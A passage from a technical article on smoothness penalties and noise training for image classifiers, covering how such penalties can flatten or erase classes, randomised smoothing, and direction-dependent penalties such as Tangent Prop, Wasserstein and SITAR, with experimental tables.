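The calculation above penalises the slope in the gap, but the usual penalty applies only at the training examples, and the gap contains none. A sudden step in the gap therefore adds nothing to the loss or the penalty at any λ. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the same argument with two training points of different classes and a boundary halfway between them. The slope at the boundary is infinite, yet the output is constant around each training point up to half the distance between them.

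If a gap separates the classes and the model can represent any function, a smoothness penalty averaged over the classes need not flatten the difference between them. Flattening can still occur if noise crosses the gap, if the classes touch, or if the network's output cannot change quickly enough inside the gap.

With input noise, what matters is the distance between the classes relative to σ. For two training points a distance D apart, with targets −1 and 1, the tanh function from the earlier two-point example gives scores of −tanh(D²/4σ²) and tanh(D²/4σ²).

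| σ | Size of the score at each point | Noisy copies that cross the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| D/4 | 0.999 | 2% |
| D/2 | 0.76 | 16% |
| D | 0.24 | 31% |

The noise has little effect while σ is well below D/2, the distance from each point to the midpoint.

If the classes touch, the scores have to change where there are examples, so a penalty applied at the examples directly discourages that change. Setting g = 0 in the first calculation gives f(x) = 1 − exp(−x/√λ) at a distance x from the edge, inside class B. The score is zero at the edge and reaches 63% of its target at a distance of √λ. Classes touch in this way when images are ambiguous or when copies of the same image have different labels.

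The third cause is a limit on how sharply the network can bend. Suppose the slope of f can change by at most κ per unit of distance, and f is flat at both edges of the gap. Then f rises the most if its slope increases from 0 to κg over the first half of the gap and returns to 0 over the second half. The total rise is κg², so reaching a difference of 2 requires κ ≥ 2/g². Halving the gap quadruples the required curvature. If the network can't bend this sharply, f must either slope inside the classes, which raises the penalty, or separate their scores by less than 2. Real networks have no fixed limit on curvature, but training may not find the sharp solution. In the sine-curve experiment by Varga and colleagues, a stronger penalty flattened the whole curve, including the parts between the samples.

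### A class surrounded by another

Let class B now fill the interval from −b to b, and let class A fill the rest of the line on both sides. The classes touch and the examples are evenly spread, so averaging the penalty over the examples is the same as averaging it over space. With the same objective as before, the score at the centre of class B is

f(0) = 1 − 2 exp(−b/√λ).

This becomes negative once √λ exceeds 1.44b. The function then assigns even the centre of class B to class A, so it no longer assigns any input to class B.

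Training with Gaussian noise has a similar limit. The best score at a point is the average target of the examples whose noisy copies land there. At the centre of class B, this average is positive only if a noise vector is more likely than not to be shorter than b, which requires σ to be below 1.48b. In the small-noise expansion, the comparable penalty weight is λ = σ², so the table uses the same scale for both methods.

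| √λ or σ | Half-width of class B with the penalty | Half-width of class B with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5b | 0.99b | 1.00b |
| 1.0b | 0.82b | 0.93b |
| 1.2b | 0.65b | 0.80b |
| 1.4b | 0.29b | 0.48b |
| 1.5b | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty gets stronger, a narrow class hardly shrinks at first and then disappears quickly. A developer who raised the strength in small steps might see almost no loss of accuracy until the narrowest classes were close to disappearing.

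In d dimensions, the corresponding shape is a ball of radius R with the other class on every side. The noise has length about σ√d, so the ball disappears when σ exceeds about R/√d. For the penalty, the limit on √λ is about 0.85R/√d when d is large. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) calculated the noise limit for two classes as 0.651R in three dimensions and 0.141R in 50. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the noise limit would be about R/55.

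This limit applies only if the other class lies in every direction. For a single rival example at distance D, the effect of the noise still depends on how D/2 compares with σ, whatever the dimension. Even if an image had 50,000 rivals, as many as there are training images in CIFAR-10, and each were 10σ away, at most 1.4% of its noisy copies would land closer to a rival than to the original. The ball is therefore a worst case. Real classes probably lie between the single rival and the ball, since an image can be changed into one of another class in many ways, but most directions in pixel space lead only to noise.

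### Total variation

Class B gradually erodes because the penalty squares the slope. For the same change in height, a squared penalty is smaller for a gradual ramp than for a sharp step, as with edges in an image, whereas total variation is the same for both because it depends only on the height.

In the problem of the surrounded class, replacing the squared penalty λ∫f′² with the total variation penalty μ∫|f′| gives a score of −1 everywhere in class A and 1 − μ/(2b) everywhere in class B. As μ increases, the score in class B falls, but the edges of the class stay where they are. When μ reaches 2b, the score reaches zero across all of class B, and the whole class disappears at once. Total variation therefore preserves boundaries better than the squared penalty, but it can still eliminate a small class.

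Li and colleagues point out that in more dimensions, the total variation of a function that is 1 inside a region and 0 outside equals the size of the region's boundary (its length in two dimensions, its surface area in three). A ball of radius R in d dimensions has a surface-to-volume ratio of d/R, which lowers the limit on μ to 2R/d. Small, compact classes are again the most vulnerable, especially in high dimensions.

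Li and colleagues also trained convolutional networks with each penalty. The table gives their results for 10,000 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. It includes a third method, which penalises the squared difference between the scores of training images from the same class and does not use input gradients.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
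|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 88.81% | 11.60% |
| Squared gradient | 88.22% | 36.40% |
| Total variation | 88.71% | 40.12% |
| Squared differences within each class | 90.57% | 0.12% |

Total variation did slightly better than the squared gradient here, but on MNIST with the same number of images its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.23% against 98.41% for the squared gradient. One would expect a small difference, because both penalties are averaged over the training images and few of those images are likely to lie on a sharp step, where total variation has its advantage.

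The in-class penalty does not penalize differences between classes, and its higher clean accuracy is consistent with the idea that flattening those differences hurts accuracy. But an unsquared version reached only 87.48%, so the gain is not reliable. The method also gave no protection against attacks. Two images of the same class can receive equal scores even if the function changes steeply near each of them.

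### Shrinking regions under randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier provably robust by averaging its decisions over noise. To classify an image, the program adds Gaussian noise to it many times and returns the class that an underlying network predicts most often. Let p₁ be the probability of that class under the noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change of Euclidean length less than

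r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this certified radius is 2.3σ. Larger guarantees therefore need more noise. The averaging covers all the space around an image, including places with no training examples, so the empty gap between classes offers less protection from flattening than it does with a gradient penalty.

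Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a bounded decision region, the set of inputs assigned to one class, shrinks and eventually vanishes as σ grows. A half-space, which has a single flat boundary, does not change, because noise is equally likely to move a point on the boundary to either side. A cone-shaped region shrinks back from its tip by a distance proportional to σ.

They then measured the accuracy of each class on CIFAR-10, using the same σ for training and prediction. A misclassified image counts as zero in the average radius over all images.

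| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average certified radius, correct images | Average certified radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

An ordinary network without noise scored 78% on its worst class and 96% on its best, a gap of 18 points. At σ = 1 the gap was 52 points. The guarantee for correctly classified images kept improving as σ increased, but beyond a σ of about 0.5 the loss of accuracy outweighed this improvement.

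Accuracy was lowest for cats at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1, and highest for ships at σ = 1. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) attributes this to cat images lying more often in bounded, convex regions that shrink, and ship images in regions that expand. This explanation fits the theory, but the accuracy figures do not measure the shapes of regions in 3,072 dimensions. The cat class may also lose accuracy first because cats resemble other animals in the data set.

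The damage was far worse when the underlying network had not trained with noise. Smoothing such a network at σ = 0.25 left at least eight of the ten classes with zero accuracy. The distances between classes were the same in both experiments, so most of that loss must have come from how the ordinary network divides the space around the images. Noise training corrects much of this. At σ = 1, drawing 10 or 25 noise vectors per training image instead of one narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes only from 51 points to about 46, so errors from sampling the noise were not the main cause of the gap. With 50 draws, the gap grew to 61 points.

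The certified radii also show how training with noise can avoid some of the shrinkage. All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, once σ exceeds about 0.71, a class region inside that ball cannot contain half of the noisy copies of any image, so smoothing cannot guarantee any prediction of that class. Yet their correctly classified images had an average certified radius of 1.07 at σ = 1, so the regions of at least some classes must have extended far beyond the ball, among inputs that are not valid images. Training with noise can expand a region into this empty space without misclassifying any example.

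### Ignoring changes that alter the class

If smoothing makes a classifier too flat, it may keep the same prediction even when an edit changes the image's true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this problem as excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found it in networks trained without a smoothness penalty. Their main experiment used an invertible network, whose full output determines the input exactly. That output contains the logits and a much longer list of numbers that the classification ignores. They combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. An optimisation method produced similar images for a standard ResNet-152.

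They attribute excessive invariance largely to the cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes if a few features predict the labels well. Excessive invariance alone is therefore not evidence that a smoothness penalty has flattened a classifier. We also need to know whether training for robustness makes the invariance worse.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that making a classifier robust to all changes up to a fixed size can make it ignore changes that alter the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used human judges to test whether such small changes can alter the class. For each of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST, their program searched for a similar digit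 of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it by at most ε per pixel. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded for 21% of the digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 88% of these edits succeeded at ε = 0.4.

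On the program's successful edits at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for the same budget never agreed with it. These percentages are imprecise because there were only a few dozen successful edits, but all the robust networks agreed less often than the ordinary one. Among networks adversarially trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, a larger budget led to lower agreement.

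One network came with a mathematical proof that it would assign the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the true class.

The experiments test the assumption behind an isotropic penalty, that the size of a change matters and its direction does not. They do not measure the effect of an input-gradient term, because these defences were not Tikhonov penalties. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, but random noise of the same length leaves the bird clearly recognisable. A classifier that treats all changes of this length alike would either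 miss the pineapple or be far too sensitive to noise.

They also explain how a classifier can be too flat and still score well on test data. In a simplified version of their model, one feature, x₁, is ½ or −½, and its sign determines the true class. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as x₁ in the data set, though not in the wider world. A classifier that uses only x₂ keeps the same prediction when each feature changes by up to 0.99, but a change of just over ½ in x₁ alters the true class, and the classifier misses it.

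An isotropic penalty pushes a linear classifier towards the same mistake. Suppose x₁ is ±½ and x₂ is ±1, their signs always agree in training, and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to be 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Then w₁² + w₂² is smallest when w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.8. The second feature gets twice the weight because its values are twice as far apart, so a smaller slope produces the same difference in scores. The input (½, −1) belongs to the positive class, but its score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier gets it wrong. The penalty has made the classifier rely on the wrong direction without reducing the difference between the training classes.

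Training on rotated and shifted digits increased agreement with the human labels, because these variations make some misleading features less useful. But with large attack budgets, the robust networks still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. Penalties that vary by input direction address the problem more directly.

### Whether real classes are far enough apart

The main objection to the flattening argument is that real classes may be well separated in input space. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes by the largest change to any pixel. They used four image data sets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

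| Data set | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Apart from these, every distance between images of different classes is more than twice the attack budget, so an attacker cannot move two such images to the same point.

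Yang and colleagues then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i)/r,

and predict the class with the smallest value. At an example of class y, the value for y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by r changes each value by at most 1, so the value for y cannot rise above any of the others. The classifier is therefore correct for every example and for every change smaller than r. Its slope is never more than 1/r, which shows that high accuracy does not require steep changes if the classes are far apart. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, compared with the usual budget of 8/255.

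Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods, not from the tasks themselves. They acknowledge that their theorem concerns complete classes, while their measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues show that this gap can be large. The closest MNIST training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, yet people saw a new digit in 21% of the automatic edits of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, although the data set appears to allow 27/255. These results weaken the case that robustness and accuracy are compatible at large budgets, but compatibility still seems plausible at the usual budgets of 0.1 and 8/255.

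Even when a good classifier exists, training may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for an artificial family of tasks. Every task in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. Yet any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the tasks. One input coordinate always reveals the label, but a small change to the input can reverse that coordinate's sign. The other coordinates determine the label robustly, through a rule that differs between tasks and is too hard to infer from the examples. The theorem does not show that image recognition has this structure, and the paper notes that human vision is both accurate and robust.

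Measurements of trained networks indicate more directly how much flattening occurs in practice. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. They measured steepness as the largest ratio of output change to input change they could find within the budget around each test image. TRADES, a relative of adversarial training, penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images.

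| Training | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 94.90% | 80.74% | 21.32% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

The gradient penalty reduced clean accuracy by 13 points, and the network misclassified 5% of its own training images, as we would expect if the penalty had flattened differences between classes. But the networks from adversarial training and TRADES were at least as smooth by this measure and fitted almost all their training images, so this degree of smoothness does not prevent a network from distinguishing the training classes. The measure depends on the scale of the outputs, so networks with similar steepness may differ in robustness.

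Most of the smoother networks' drop in test accuracy came from a wider gap between training and test accuracy. Even for the gradient penalty, lower training accuracy accounts for only 5 of the 13 points lost. Yang and colleagues found that dropout could narrow this gap. On SVHN, adding dropout to a weaker setting of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while halving the steepness. Clean accuracy was still 2.6 points lower than with ordinary training and dropout.

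## Penalties that treat input directions differently

An anisotropic penalty can leave a classifier sensitive to the input directions that separate the classes, if developers know which input changes don't affect the true class. The mathematics is a small extension of Bishop's derivation, but finding the right directions is much harder.

### The general form

Suppose the noise ξ has mean zero and a covariance matrix Σ(x), which may differ from one input to the next. The average of (ξ·∇f)² is then ∇fᵀΣ(x)∇f instead of σ²‖∇f‖². For squared error, the noise therefore acts as the penalty

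½ ∇fᵀΣ(x)∇f,

plus a curvature term that vanishes where the network fits its targets. For cross-entropy, the penalty is ½ Tr(S J Σ(x) Jᵀ), where J is the Jacobian of the logits and S is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ from the earlier derivation.

Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which the noise components are uncorrelated. If the variances along them are s₁², s₂², …, then

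∇fᵀΣ∇f = s₁²(u₁·∇f)² + s₂²(u₂·∇f)² + …

The penalty on each direction is proportional to the variance of the noise along it, and a direction without noise is free.

The same matrix, Σ, determines which attacks the penalty is suited to. For changes δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ε², the largest first-order rise in f is ε√(∇fᵀΣ∇f). These changes fill an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the noise is strong. An attacker who can make any change up to a given Euclidean length is not confined to that ellipsoid.

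If Σ is the same for all inputs, an anisotropic penalty is an isotropic penalty on rescaled inputs. Doubling the noise on one coordinate has the same effect on the penalty as measuring that coordinate in units twice as large. Choosing an isotropic penalty is therefore also a judgement about directions, because it treats a one-unit change as equally important in every coordinate.

### A linear example

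Take two equally common classes with targets 1 and −1. Their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 0.25 and the second has variance 0.01. A linear classifier f(x) = w·x minimises

average of (f(x) − t)² + λ₁w₁² + λ₂w₂².

The table shows results for different penalty weights. The output gap is the difference between the scores at the two class means, and the distance to the boundary is measured from a class mean. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against an attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3.

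| Penalty | λ₁, λ₂ | Output gap | Distance to the boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 1.78 | 0.39 | 99.8% | 74.7% |
| Isotropic | 1, 1 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Second coordinate only | 0, 1 | 1.60 | 1.01 | 97.8% | 92.2% |
| First coordinate only | 1, 0 | 1.66 | 0.24 | 99.1% | 27.7% |
| In proportion to in-class variance | 0.25, 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.39 | 99.8% | 74.7% |

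Both coordinates are equally informative, since each class mean lies two in-class standard deviations from zero in either one. But the means and standard deviation are five times smaller in the second coordinate. Without a penalty, the classifier gives that coordinate five times the weight, so a small change in the input can flip the prediction. The isotropic penalty and the penalty on the second coordinate both shift weight to the first coordinate, which raises the distance to the boundary to about 1. The isotropic penalty also halves the output gap, while the penalty on the second coordinate keeps most of it.

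For a linear classifier, the anisotropic penalty's apparent advantage in output is only a matter of scale. Multiplying the isotropic solution's scores by 1.76 would close the difference without moving its boundary, which is slightly better on all three of the other measures. No boundary could be farther than 1.02 from both class means, so the isotropic penalty had almost no room to improve. The example shows that a classifier can become robust without its scores shrinking much, but not that the shrinkage under the isotropic penalty did any harm.

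Shrinkage does harm when it moves the boundary, as when a strong isotropic penalty erased the class surrounded by another class. If those inputs had a second coordinate unrelated to the class, a penalty on that coordinate alone, however strong, would leave the surrounded class intact.

The last two rows of the table show the risk of using in-class variation as a guide. Inputs of the same class differ mostly in the first coordinate, but penalising sensitivity to it pushes the classifier towards the second coordinate and makes it far easier to attack. If the penalty is exactly proportional to the in-class variances, the boundary does not move, however strong the penalty, because the squared loss already takes that variation into account and noise of the same shape only shrinks the scores. A penalty can therefore make the classifier more invariant to the variation found in the data without increasing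 the distance to the boundary.

### Measuring image changes by how far brightness moves

Lin and colleagues derive Σ(x) from a different measure of distance between images, the Wasserstein-2 distance. It treats the brightness of each pixel as an amount of sand. If two images have equal total brightness, the sand in the first can be rearranged to match the second. Each amount of sand moved is multiplied by the square of the distance it travels, and the results are added up. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the smallest total that any rearrangement can achieve.

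If a black image has one bright pixel of value 1, moving that pixel one position changes the image by a Euclidean distance of √2, and so does moving it ten positions. The Wasserstein distances for these moves are 1 and 10. The Wasserstein distance is closer to how people see images, because it stays small when a pen stroke shifts slightly, even if many pixel values change completely.

Near an image x, the squared distance to x + ξ is approximately ξᵀG(x)ξ for some matrix G(x). Lin and colleagues use noise with covariance σ²G(x)⁻¹, which makes changes of small Wasserstein size common and changes of large Wasserstein size rare. Their theorem covers any space with a smoothly varying matrix of this kind, known as a Riemannian metric. For a loss l that depends on the network's output f,

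expected noisy loss = loss + ½σ² × average of [l″ ∇fᵀG⁻¹∇f + l′ Δ_G f] + smaller terms,

where l′ and l″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to f, and Δ_G is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the counterpart of the Laplacian in a curved space. With G equal to the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary expansion.

The Laplace–Beltrami term is correct only if the noise moves the image along the shortest paths of the curved space. If a program adds ξ to the pixel values instead, an ordinary Taylor expansion gives the trace of G⁻¹ times the Hessian, which lacks part of Δ_G f. Lin and colleagues use only the gradient term, which this discrepancy does not affect. They drop the Laplace–Beltrami term because l′ vanishes when the network fits its training labels.

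For the Wasserstein metric, the gradient term has a simple form. Write gᵢ for the derivative of f with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ for the brightness of that pixel, up to a correction for pixels with fewer neighbours. Then

∇fᵀG⁻¹∇f = sum over pairs of nearby pixels of ωᵢⱼ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² (bᵢ + bⱼ)/2,

where ωᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for the pair. Moving a little brightness from pixel i to pixel j changes the output in proportion to gⱼ − gᵢ, so the squared difference measures sensitivity to that move. The last factor weights it by how much brightness is there to be moved. The program computes the ordinary input gradient once and then compares neighbouring entries, which adds almost nothing to the cost of a Euclidean penalty.

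Lin and colleagues also tested this penalty in their CIFAR-10 experiment, training a ResNet-20 without the usual random shifts and flips of the images. They searched over the penalty strength and, for the Wasserstein version, the radius within which pixels count as neighbours. The table gives error rates.

| Test images | No penalty | Euclidean penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.29% | 15.61% | 15.35% |
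| One-step attack, ε = 8/255 | 82.22% | 31.10% | 30.20% |
| One-step attack, ε = 25/255 | 89.72% | 66.83% | 44.32% |
| 20-step attack, ε = 8/255 | 90.15% | 40.06% | 32.12% |

The two penalties perform almost equally on clean images, with a difference of 26 images out of 10,000. The Wasserstein version does clearly better against the 20-step attack, and its lead is larger against the strong one-step attack.

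In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues slid each of 1,000 test images across the frame and counted how often the predicted label changed. Horizontal sequences averaged 10.0 changes without a penalty, 7.9 with the Euclidean penalty and 6.5 with the Wasserstein penalty. Vertical sequences averaged 9.9, 9.4 and 8.0. Fewer changes indicate more of the in-class invariance that the method is designed to produce, but the count does not measure whether the labels are right, and a network that always gave the same answer would score zero. They did not compare their penalty with training on shifted images, which addresses the same weakness directly.

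The attack results are hard to take at face value. An error of 32.12% means a robust accuracy of about 68%. That is within six points of the best network on the leaderboard kept by Croce and colleagues, and well above the PreActResNet-18 trained adversarially with 100 million extra images. A ResNet-20 trained only on the original images, without attacks, should fall far below both.

The most likely explanation is gradient masking, which was already suspected for the Euclidean penalty. Training penalised the gradient of the loss, which both attacks follow, rather than the gradient of f in the theorem. Twenty steps of a single attack is also a weak test by present standards. The Wasserstein penalty may still be better than the Euclidean one, but the experiment cannot distinguish more robustness from more masking. It also covers only one small network and does not report how much results varied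 between training runs.

The formula can also miss sensitivity in black areas. If two neighbouring pixels are black, the factor (bᵢ + bⱼ)/2 is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the penalty, however sensitive the classifier is to either pixel. Take a row of four pixels with brightnesses 0, 1, 0 and 0, and compare only adjacent pixels. A classifier with the gradient (0, 0, 0, 5) responds strongly to light in the last pixel, and its Euclidean penalty is 25. Its Wasserstein penalty is zero because the last two pixels have no brightness to exchange. An attacker limited only by the change to each pixel can still add light there. CIFAR-10 hardly tests this weakness because photographs have few large black areas, but most of an MNIST image is black.

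The Wasserstein penalty also does not penalize sensitivity to brightening every pixel equally, since gᵢ − gⱼ is zero for a uniform gradient. On a plain grey image, the penalty is large for gradients that alternate from pixel to pixel and small for gradients that change slowly across the image. Part of its effect may therefore come from reducing sensitivity to fine patterns, which a much simpler penalty could also do.

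### Directions from known distortions

A developer who knows that certain input changes should not affect the classification can penalise the network's response to them directly. *Tangent Prop* (Simard, Victorri and colleagues, 1991) did this for a character recogniser, whose output should not change when a character is slightly shifted, rotated or resized. It trained the network on both the labels and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to distortions the researchers chose.

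Gradually rotating an image traces a curve through input space. The tangent vector v is the curve's initial direction, and a program can approximate it by rotating the image slightly, subtracting the original and dividing by the angle. The derivative of the logits along the curve is Jv. It should be zero for an invariant network, so the penalty is ‖Jv‖², summed over the chosen distortions. In the general form, Σ(x) is the sum of the matrices vvᵀ.

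In the two-pixel example from the beginning, the right pixel varies at random within both classes, so the tangent vector is (0, 1). The logits 3x₁ + x₂ and 2 − x₁ have derivatives 1 and 0 along this vector, so the tangent penalty is 1. The isotropic penalty was 11 because it also included 10 from the left pixel, which determines the class.

Tangent vectors describe only small distortions. If an image rotates by 5 degrees, a point ten pixels from the centre moves about 0.9 pixels, which is a sizeable part of the width of a handwritten stroke. A network can have a zero derivative at the original angle and still change its answer a few degrees away. Training on rotated copies covers a range of angles but needs more examples per image.

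### Directions from the shape of the data

For many kinds of data, nobody can list all the harmless changes to an input. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen and colleagues assume that the inputs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the data surface, and take the directions from it. They test three kinds of noise.

Tangent noise, the projected Gaussian noise mentioned earlier, has covariance σ²P, where P is the matrix that projects onto the tangent directions. For a network that fits its targets, the penalty becomes ½σ²‖P∇f‖², where P∇f is the gradient's component along the surface.

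A straight step along a tangent leaves a curved surface. On a circle of radius R, a tangent step of length s ends about s²/(2R) outside the circle. Geodesic noise stays on the surface by moving the same distance along a locally shortest path. Brownian noise takes many tiny random steps on the surface, with σ² as the total duration of the walk. When the noise is small, tangent, geodesic and Brownian noise should have about the same effect.

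The experiments trained networks with three layers of 64 units to predict a number at each point of a known surface in three dimensions, usually from 200 examples. The clearest result came from the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled into a spiral. Test error, as a fraction of the error without noise, was 1.00 with ordinary noise, 0.62 with tangent noise, 0.47 with geodesic noise and 0.46 with Brownian noise. Two points on neighbouring layers of the roll are close in space but far apart along the sheet, so ordinary noise can move an example off its own layer towards one where the target is quite different, which noise that follows the sheet does not do.

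On the other five surfaces, including spheres and rings, no kind of noise changed the error by more than the uncertainty of five training runs. Each method used the noise level that worked best for it. The benefit seems to depend on the surface folding back close to itself. It is an open question whether image classes do this, and the experiments did not include classifiers or attacks. For images, a program would first have to estimate the surface, which could introduce errors.

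The class can also change along the surface. If a chain of plausible digits connects a 4 to a 9, the path between them runs along the surface, and tangent noise penalises sensitivity to movement along that path. Tangent propagation avoids this problem if the developer lists only distortions that preserve the class.

### Sensitivity off the data surface

A serious objection to all tangent methods is that an attacker need not stay on the data surface. Suppose every training input lies on the line x₂ = 0, and the classifier is f(x) = x₁ + cx₂. On this line f equals x₁ for any c, so neither the loss nor the tangent penalty depends on c, and training leaves c at its random initial value. At the input (1, 0), the distance to the boundary is 1/√(1 + c²), which is 1 for c = 0 but only about 0.1 for c = 10. An isotropic penalty would push c to zero, and this part of the penalty would not worsen the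 fit.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates. If the images lay near a 30-dimensional surface, tangent noise would leave 3,042 directions unpenalised at each image, and penalising ten hand-picked distortions would leave 3,062. An attacker can combine these directions even if the classifier responds only weakly to each one.

This suggests the opposite weighting for robustness. If all real inputs lie on the surface, a classifier never needs to respond to changes that move an input off it, so a strong penalty on those changes would not flatten the differences between classes. Along the surface, the penalty should be weaker in directions that lead to other classes.

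The argument is weaker if the data lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. In the linear example, the second coordinate varied so little that a surface-finding method might have discarded it as noise, yet it carried as much information about the class as the first. Penalising sensitivity to it reduced clean accuracy from 99.8% to 97.8%. Developers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to make a classifier insensitive to directions that carry real but fragile evidence.

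### SITAR and the axes that predict the label

Directions in pixel space rarely correspond to anything a person would name. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025, revised 2026) instead applies an anisotropic penalty to a learned representation of the image. Its method, SITAR, targets shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, a network trained to recognise waterbirds may have learned to detect water instead of the birds.

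SITAR uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training encourages the latents to vary independently, so that ideally each one describes a single feature, such as colour. SITAR then calculates vⱼ, the absolute correlation between each latent uⱼ and the label, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σvⱼ to that latent. The latents most strongly correlated with the label therefore get the most noise.

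The classifier has to give the right label for the noisy latents. A second term in the objective, the consistency term, penalises the squared difference between the logits with and without the noise. If that term has weight 1, the theorem states that for small σ

expected loss ≈ loss + σ² × sum over j of vⱼ² [Jⱼᵀ(½S + I)Jⱼ + ½ Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∂²zₖ/∂uⱼ²],

where Jⱼ is the vector of derivatives of the logits zₖ with respect to latent j, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The part with ½S is the familiar cross-entropy penalty, and the part with the identity matrix I comes from the consistency term. Both are anisotropic, with σ²vⱼ² as the diagonal of Σ.

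The last part is the original Laplacian term with new weights. Pal and colleagues call it a curvature regulariser and chose GELU, a smooth activation function, to keep it from vanishing. Like the original, it can be negative, in which case it rewards curvature.

The main controlled test uses coloured MNIST digits. The label indicates whether the digit is below five, but it is wrong for a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly from its shape would score 75%. How often colour matches the label in training varies by version, and that relationship no longer holds in the shifted test set.

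| Training images whose colour matches the label | Ordinary training, shifted test | SITAR, shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

SITAR's accuracy hardly depends on the strength of the shortcut, and Pal and colleagues used the same settings throughout. Two competing methods give more weight to examples that are difficult for an ordinary network. Their accuracy also fell to 0% when colour always matched the label, because there were then no difficult examples.

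Further tests support the claim that the choice of directions matters. Adding equal noise to all latents did not improve accuracy on the shifted test, and SITAR did not improve it either when the autoencoder mixed several features in each latent.

Noise without the consistency term also failed, although the theorem shows that noise alone adds a penalty. A rough calculation suggests that colour still predicted the label better than shape could, even with the noise. Suppose the colour latent takes the values −1 and 1, and colour matches the label 90% of the time. With σ = 1 and the measured correlation of 0.72, the noise reverses the apparent colour about 8% of the time, so noisy colour still predicts the label with 83% accuracy. Training therefore continues to favour colour until the consistency term increases the penalty for using it.

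Results on photographs are mixed. In one series of experiments, the training data contained no counterexamples to the shortcut. In the CelebA face images used for training, for instance, every blond person was a woman and everyone else was a man. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing combination of class and shortcut, averaged over several runs. Chroma-VAE is a rival method that confines the shortcut to some of the latents and discards them.

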